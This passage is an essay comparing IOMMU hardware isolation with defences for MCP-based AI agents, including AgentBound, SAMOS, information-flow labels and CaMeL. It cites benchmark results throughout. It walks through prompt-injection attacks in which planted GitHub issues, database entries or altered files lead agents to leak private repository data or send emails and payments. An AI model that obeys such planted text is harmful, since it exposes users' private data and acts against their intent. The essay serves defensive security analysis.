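Like an IOMMU, the AgentBound sandbox denies access by default, so each MCP server starts with no privileges. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) gives the example of a tool that adds numbers, which should get no access to files or the network because it needs none. Denying by default can break things. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that if a server needs a kind of access missing from their list, it may not work fully until someone updates the list. Fear of such problems kept the IOMMU off on many Linux machines for years. A plugin sandbox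 that users have to turn on themselves would probably protect few of them.

The second rule is to keep a separate permission table for each plugin. On macOS, a single table for all devices let one network card read traffic meant for another. AgentBound's separate manifests and containers prevent the direct equivalent, so a weather server doesn't gain access to a folder the user opened for a file server. But all the connected tools still share the model's context, which works rather like macOS's shared table because any plugin can add to it and the model can pass its contents to any other plugin. This comparison is an inference, not a finding by Bühler and colleagues.

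Each grant should also be as small as possible. An IOMMU grants access to whole pages of memory, so a device can also reach any other data on the same page as its buffer. Plugin permissions can be just as coarse. One developer who reviewed an AgentBound manifest objected that a general permission to read environment variables should cover only the variables the server used. Bühler and colleagues agreed and replied that their system asks the user for specific variables when the server starts.

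Access keys are harder to narrow. Ntousakis points out that GitHub's MCP server uses the user's key and can reach every repository the key covers. A container can limit the server to GitHub's address, but that can still leave all of the user's private repositories within reach. The user would need a key with fewer privileges, and only GitHub can enforce those limits.

A plugin should lose access promptly once it no longer needs it. Delayed clearing of the IOTLB let cards keep access for longer than they needed it. AgentBound makes users approve frequently changing permissions, such as those for folders, each time the server runs. A user may also need to withdraw approval because a plugin has changed. Microsoft's tutorial *MCP Security Gateway* describes software between the agent and its servers that keeps checking for altered tool definitions after the first approval.

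Withdrawing access is likely to be less effective for plugins than for cards. After a mapping is cleared, a card may still have a copy of data it has read, but it can't read more through that mapping. A plugin that has copied an access key can keep using it from another computer until the service that issued the key cancels it. Text that a plugin has added to the model's context can also keep influencing the model after the user removes the plugin, at least until the session ends.

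The fifth rule is to distrust a plugin's description of itself. Linux gave Thunderclap's card unrestricted access to memory because the card reported that it supported address translation. MCP tools can likewise carry optional annotations describing their behavior, such as that a tool only reads data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests using these annotations for servers that supply no better information. A tool annotated as read-only and closed to the outside world could then run without further checks. This would save work when developers are honest, but it risks repeating Linux's mistake because a malicious developer could add the same annotations.

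A tool's description is also a claim about what the tool does. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents an isolated-planning defence against poisoned descriptions. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, an agent with this defence used about 1.45 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected agent and took about 3.7 times as long. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes verifying each tool's identity and integrity cryptographically at every call. That could reveal that someone had replaced or altered a tool, but it would not show that the original was harmless.

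Checks also have to happen outside the plugin. The IOMMU works because a card's requests must pass through it to reach memory. Tool calls have a similar checkpoint. *Governed MCP* observes that they all use one method in the protocol, whatever agent software makes them, so a single gateway can inspect every call. The gateway still needs a sandbox alongside it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the gateway as controlling what an agent may call and the sandbox as controlling what it can do.

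Finally, protection must be active before any of the plugin's code runs, including its installation code. Computers that turn on the IOMMU late are unprotected during part of startup, and AgentBound has a similar gap because it installs a server's package before applying the network limits. AgentBound could close this gap by installing the package in a temporary container with network access but no user data, then copying the result into a second container with the final limits and the approved folders. Malicious installation code could still alter the package, but there would be no user data for it to steal, and the altered package would run under the final limits. Bühler and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

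### The confused deputy

An IOMMU uses the device's identifier, an address and a permission bit to decide whether to allow a request. The content of the data doesn't matter. If a network card writes "send me the password" into its buffer, the bytes are stored in memory and nothing else happens. But when a plugin returns the same sentence, the agent's model reads it and may obey it, using any other tool the agent has. Every request the model then makes can be within the permissions of the tool that carries it out.

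In Ntousakis's version of an attack on GitHub's MCP server, a user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository. An attacker has posted an issue there, as anyone can, asking for a README chapter about the project's author and a list of everything else the author is working on. The agent reads the issue, lists the user's repositories, opens a private one that contains personal information and copies the information into the public README. The server contains no malicious code, and the user's key permits every step. A container would not stop the attack, because all the traffic goes to GitHub.

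Security researchers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics about its own use. The company gave the compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could save these statistics, but the directory also held the billing records.

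Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the code for writing the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and that permission, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

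Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability to pass for that file.

The same idea would sometimes help an agent. If the user gave it a key for the public repository only, the attack through the GitHub issue would fail. The idea would help less if the task needed both repositories, because the agent would then legitimately hold both permissions. A programmer could also attach a different authority to each of the compiler's file names, because the user's file name arrived as a separate input and the name of the statistics file was built in. This is harder with a model, which receives the user's request and the attacker's issue as one sequence of text.

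### Why a driver is easier to fix than a model

Confused deputy attacks, in which a trusted program is tricked into misusing its privileges, also occur with hardware devices. In GPUBreach, a false message caused the graphics driver to overwrite kernel memory using the driver's own privileges, which the IOMMU could not prevent. The comparison between devices and plugins therefore doesn't fail just because plugins can do harm through a permitted channel.

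The repair is different because the driver can copy each message to memory the GPU cannot access and check its size before using it. That check is correct for every possible message. Finding every place that needs such a check can take years, but programmers know what a correct driver should do at each one.

Nobody has found an equivalent check for a model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data internally, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David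 C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

Some tasks also require the model to act on text written by strangers. A user who asks an agent to deal with GitHub issues wants it to carry out the reasonable requests in them, so a filter that removed every instruction from the issues would also remove the task.

Newer models are much harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, without any outside defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The paper cautions that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.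 A low rate also doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a rate of only 2.1%, but it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

David C recommends limiting what a fooled model can do, with safeguards that don't depend on a model. One simple rule, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent that had just read a stranger's GitHub issue would then have no more access to private repositories than the stranger does.

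### SAMOS and labels that follow the data

SAMOS, the system Ntousakis developed, applies a similar rule at a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. The developer or administrator labels each tool according to whether it reads confidential data and whether it writes to confidential places. Each label is either "high" or "low". The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

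In the GitHub attack, the agent first reads issues from a public repository, so the gateway labels the session "low". The model then follows the attacker's instructions and tries to open a private repository. The gateway blocks the request because the session already contains public text, so the attacker gets no private data even though the attack fooled the model.

Like an IOMMU, SAMOS applies fixed rules from a table and does not judge what the text means. But an IOMMU ignores what a device has read before, whereas SAMOS considers the earlier calls in a session, so it is suited to stopping attacks in which each step is harmless by itself. It would also block an honest request to compare a public issue with private notes. For tasks that mix the two kinds of data, Ntousakis suggests running a separate session with a different agent.

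One GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so a single label can't describe it. Its developer would have to make the tool report each file's confidentiality or split it into two tools.

The evidence for SAMOS is limited to this one case study, which does not measure speed or how many ordinary tasks still work. People also have to write the labels by hand, though IBM Research describes a talk on inferring them automatically from an agent's source code, configuration and runtime behaviour. SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly, so it needs a sandbox to contain a malicious server. Ntousakis recommends deriving the container's limits from each tool's declared needs.

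Microsoft uses finer labels that record whether data is trustworthy and exactly who may read it. Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer some unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it has to ask Alex before replying to Marco.

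This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent. It would also delay a reply that didn't mention the sales figures, because the label depends on what the model has read rather than what it wrote. Such cases add to the approval requests that Microsoft hopes to reduce.

GitHub's MCP server can now supply labels of this kind. The coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI has experimental support for them, but only for some of the tools on GitHub's server and none on other MCP servers.

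### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A privileged model sees this request but not the notes. It writes a short Python program to find the notes, have them summarised and send the summary. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a security policy before each tool call.

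If the notes contain an instruction to email them to an attacker, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The attacker could still make the summary misleading. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker could also change it, and the policy checks are for cases like this.

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains why the plan alone stops so many attacks. It examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that a plan for the task would never include, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the step that the attacker wanted to misuse.

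*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but later tests found a substantial performance penalty. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use with GPT-4o. CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to CaMeL's many stages, which include writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

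| Study | Models and tasks | Cost of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | Completed tasks fell by more than half, to 30% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, industrial maintenance | Completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 only, industrial maintenance | Completed tasks fell by 13.4 points on average |
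| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking tasks | 67% completed with policy checks off, 37.5% with them on |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output for the median task |

Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues saw happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Stronger models tend to anticipate more of these situations, so such failures may keep getting rarer as models improve.

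Policy checks have a separate drawback. With the checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed, but it also refused many legitimate actions. The banking test has only 16 tasks, so the size of the drop in completed tasks is uncertain.

CaMeL can also fail as the IOMMU has, through gaps in the software around a sound principle. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that allowed the file's contents to determine which tool to call, with every tool available. Without policy checks, this gave control back to the attacker. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line of the program changes the variable, so it doesn't detect when a program reveals a secret by leaving a variable unchanged.

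Another gap appears when one CaMeL agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the applicants' details to an outside address. They set up a main agent that fetched the details through a second agent, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents handled the instruction as data. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and sent the email. The driver attacked in GPUBreach similarly trusted messages from the GPU.

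Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded in their tests, and the share of completed tasks fell by only another 3.2 points on average. Their design covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, but not agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a system whose information-flow rules they proved correct with a proof checker. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules always on, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. They achieved this by letting the agent's plan mark particular pieces of untrusted data as acceptable before the agent sees them. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were repetitions of the same case, in which the user told the agent to make a payment according to a text file whose contents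 the attacker had replaced.

One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. A rule could block it only by forbidding all payments based on untrusted files, which would also block the task the user wanted done. An IOMMU has the same limit, since it lets a network card deliver a forged packet to the right buffer. Network software can detect many forgeries by checking a cryptographic signature, and an agent that pays bills from a file would need similar evidence of who wrote the file.
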